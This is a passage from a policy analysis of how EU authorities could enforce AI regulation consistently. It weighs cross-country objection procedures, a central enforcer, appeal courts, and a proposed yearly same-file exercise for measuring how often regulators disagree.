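Authorities and the Commission can propose joint investigations into types of high-risk system that pose a serious risk in two or more countries. In such an investigation, the Irish and Italian authorities could both see a CV-ranking tool's source code and the employers' records. This would remove differences caused by unequal evidence, but each authority would still make its own decision.

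The procedure for objecting to another country's measure is more powerful. Suppose the Italian authority decides that a facial-expression module is banned emotion recognition and orders the vendor to remove it. A vendor that complies must fix the product everywhere in the EU. If the vendor refuses, the Italian authority can stop sales in Italy, and must then notify the Commission and the other countries. They have 30 days to object if the case concerns a banned practice, and three months otherwise. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and every country must act against the product. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure was justified, and Italy must end it if it was not. The Commission has 60 days from the notification to decide on a banned practice and six months for other breaches.

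The procedure works well for correcting a strict authority's wrong decisions and spreading its right ones, but it does much less about a lenient authority. If the Irish authority clears the same module, other authorities have no measure to object to. If it never examines the module, it does not even have a result to report. The procedure also covers restrictions on products but not fines, so it would not have changed the Austrian regulator's decision not to fine Clearview.

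### One central enforcer

A single enforcer removes the differences between authorities. Companies can no longer choose a lenient country, and nobody needs a procedure for objections. The EU has a single enforcer for general-purpose models and, since the 2026 amendment, for some AI systems.

If the authorities merged, differences between officials would remain. Suppose that the authorities' average fines for the same breach have a standard deviation of €1 million, and that fines set by officials within each authority also have a standard deviation of €1 million. The total standard deviation is about €1.4 million, and merging the authorities would reduce it by about 30%, to €1 million.

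A merger makes the average decision more accurate only if the central office is better than a typical national authority. If it is no better, it is as likely as any of them to be €1 million too strict or too lenient, and every company in the EU would face the same error. One successful appeal would correct that error everywhere, but officials would no longer have other authorities' decisions to compare with their own.

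Banking provides some evidence. Since November 2014 the European Central Bank has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, while national supervisors have kept most of the smaller ones. The economists Haselmann, Singla and Vig found that centrally supervised banks had to hold more capital than nationally supervised banks against loans to the same firm. National supervisors had been more lenient with larger banks, and this leniency disappeared. But the banks' risk estimates became less informative, and some risky lending moved to smaller banks. The 2026 amendment also divides companies between two levels of supervision, so AI developers may leave riskier products to start-ups under national supervision.

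A central office also needs enough staff, although national authorities could still gather evidence for it and warn it about local problems. The case for central decisions is strongest where a few large companies sell the same product in every country, and weakest where employers and public bodies use AI locally.

### Appeal courts

Courts can make regulators more consistent without abolishing any of them, but the effect depends heavily on how strictly courts review decisions. In American sentencing, for example, Yang found that disparity doubled after the guidelines became advisory, and it grew most after appeal courts had to defer to trial judges.

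European courts do more to make the law uniform than to make fines uniform. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that authorities can impose a GDPR fine only for an intentional or negligent breach, and this now binds all of them. But when a national court refers a question, the Court of Justice interprets the law and does not set the fine. National judges may also resist a common method for calculating fines. *New finesses for fines in GDPR enforcement*, by the law firm Dittmar & Indrenius, describes a 2020 ruling by a court in Bonn that calculating fines from turnover can produce disproportionate results. The Bonn court cut a fine against the telecoms company 1&1 from €9.55 million to €900,000.

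Delay is the main drawback. Luxembourg fined Amazon in July 2021, and a court annulled the fine in March 2026. Clearview's British case was still open more than four years after the fine. By March 2025, three and a half years after WhatsApp's fine, the Court of Justice had not yet decided whether the company could even sue the EDPB directly. A ruling that comes four years after a product's launch may concern a version that nobody uses any more, although it can still guide later cases.

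### A design for measuring consistency

Evaluating any of these tools requires a measure of how often AI authorities disagree, and comparing their ordinary decisions will not provide one for years. TRAC's *Surprising Judge-to-Judge Variations* included only American judges who had each sentenced at least 50 defendants, which still left 885 judges and 372,232 sentences. Few AI authorities will soon have 50 comparable decisions.

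A yearly same-file exercise would be faster. Thirty files would be enough for a useful overall figure: ten simple transparency cases, ten listed high-risk systems with doubtful data or documents, and ten systems that are hard to classify. If the disagreement rate varies between files with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, thirty files would measure the average to within about 7 points, compared with about 23 points for three files. The margin for each group of ten would be about 12 points, so figures for one type of case would become reliable only after several years.

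Not every authority needs to decide every file. If all 27 countries take part and each decides ten of the thirty files, nine countries decide each file. That gives 36 pairs of decisions to compare per file and 1,080 in all. At three working days per decision, each country would spend 30 days a year on the exercise, compared with 90 if it decided every file.

Two additions would make the results more useful. Each authority could give two of its ten files to two officials who work separately. If these pairs disagree almost as often as officials in different countries do, a central enforcer would not help much, and training or peer review would be a better choice. The organisers could also plant a clear breach in ten of the files. The share of authorities that find it would measure accuracy, which agreement alone does not measure.

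The exercise would not test how authorities choose whom to inspect, because each would be given its files. To test that, campaign groups could send the same complaint about one real product to authorities in all 27 countries, as they did in five countries against Clearview. Researchers would then record which authorities opened a case, how long it took and what happened.

The organisers should publish the following:

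- For each file, once the exercise is over: the file itself, how many authorities chose each classification, finding and remedy, and the range of proposed fines as a share of turnover.
- For each real fine: the company's turnover, the seriousness of the breach, the starting amount and every adjustment, which the GDPR guidelines do not require.
- For each authority: the number of complaints, inspections and cases closed without a decision. Authorities already report annually to the Commission, so these figures could go into the same report.

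Naming the strictest and most lenient authorities is riskier. After King County began displaying restaurants' ratings in public, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations, although Ho and Elias found no matching improvement in the kitchens. An authority that expects to appear in a ranking could likewise adjust its answers to avoid standing out. It would be safer, in the first few years, to tell each authority its own position privately and publish all the positions without names.
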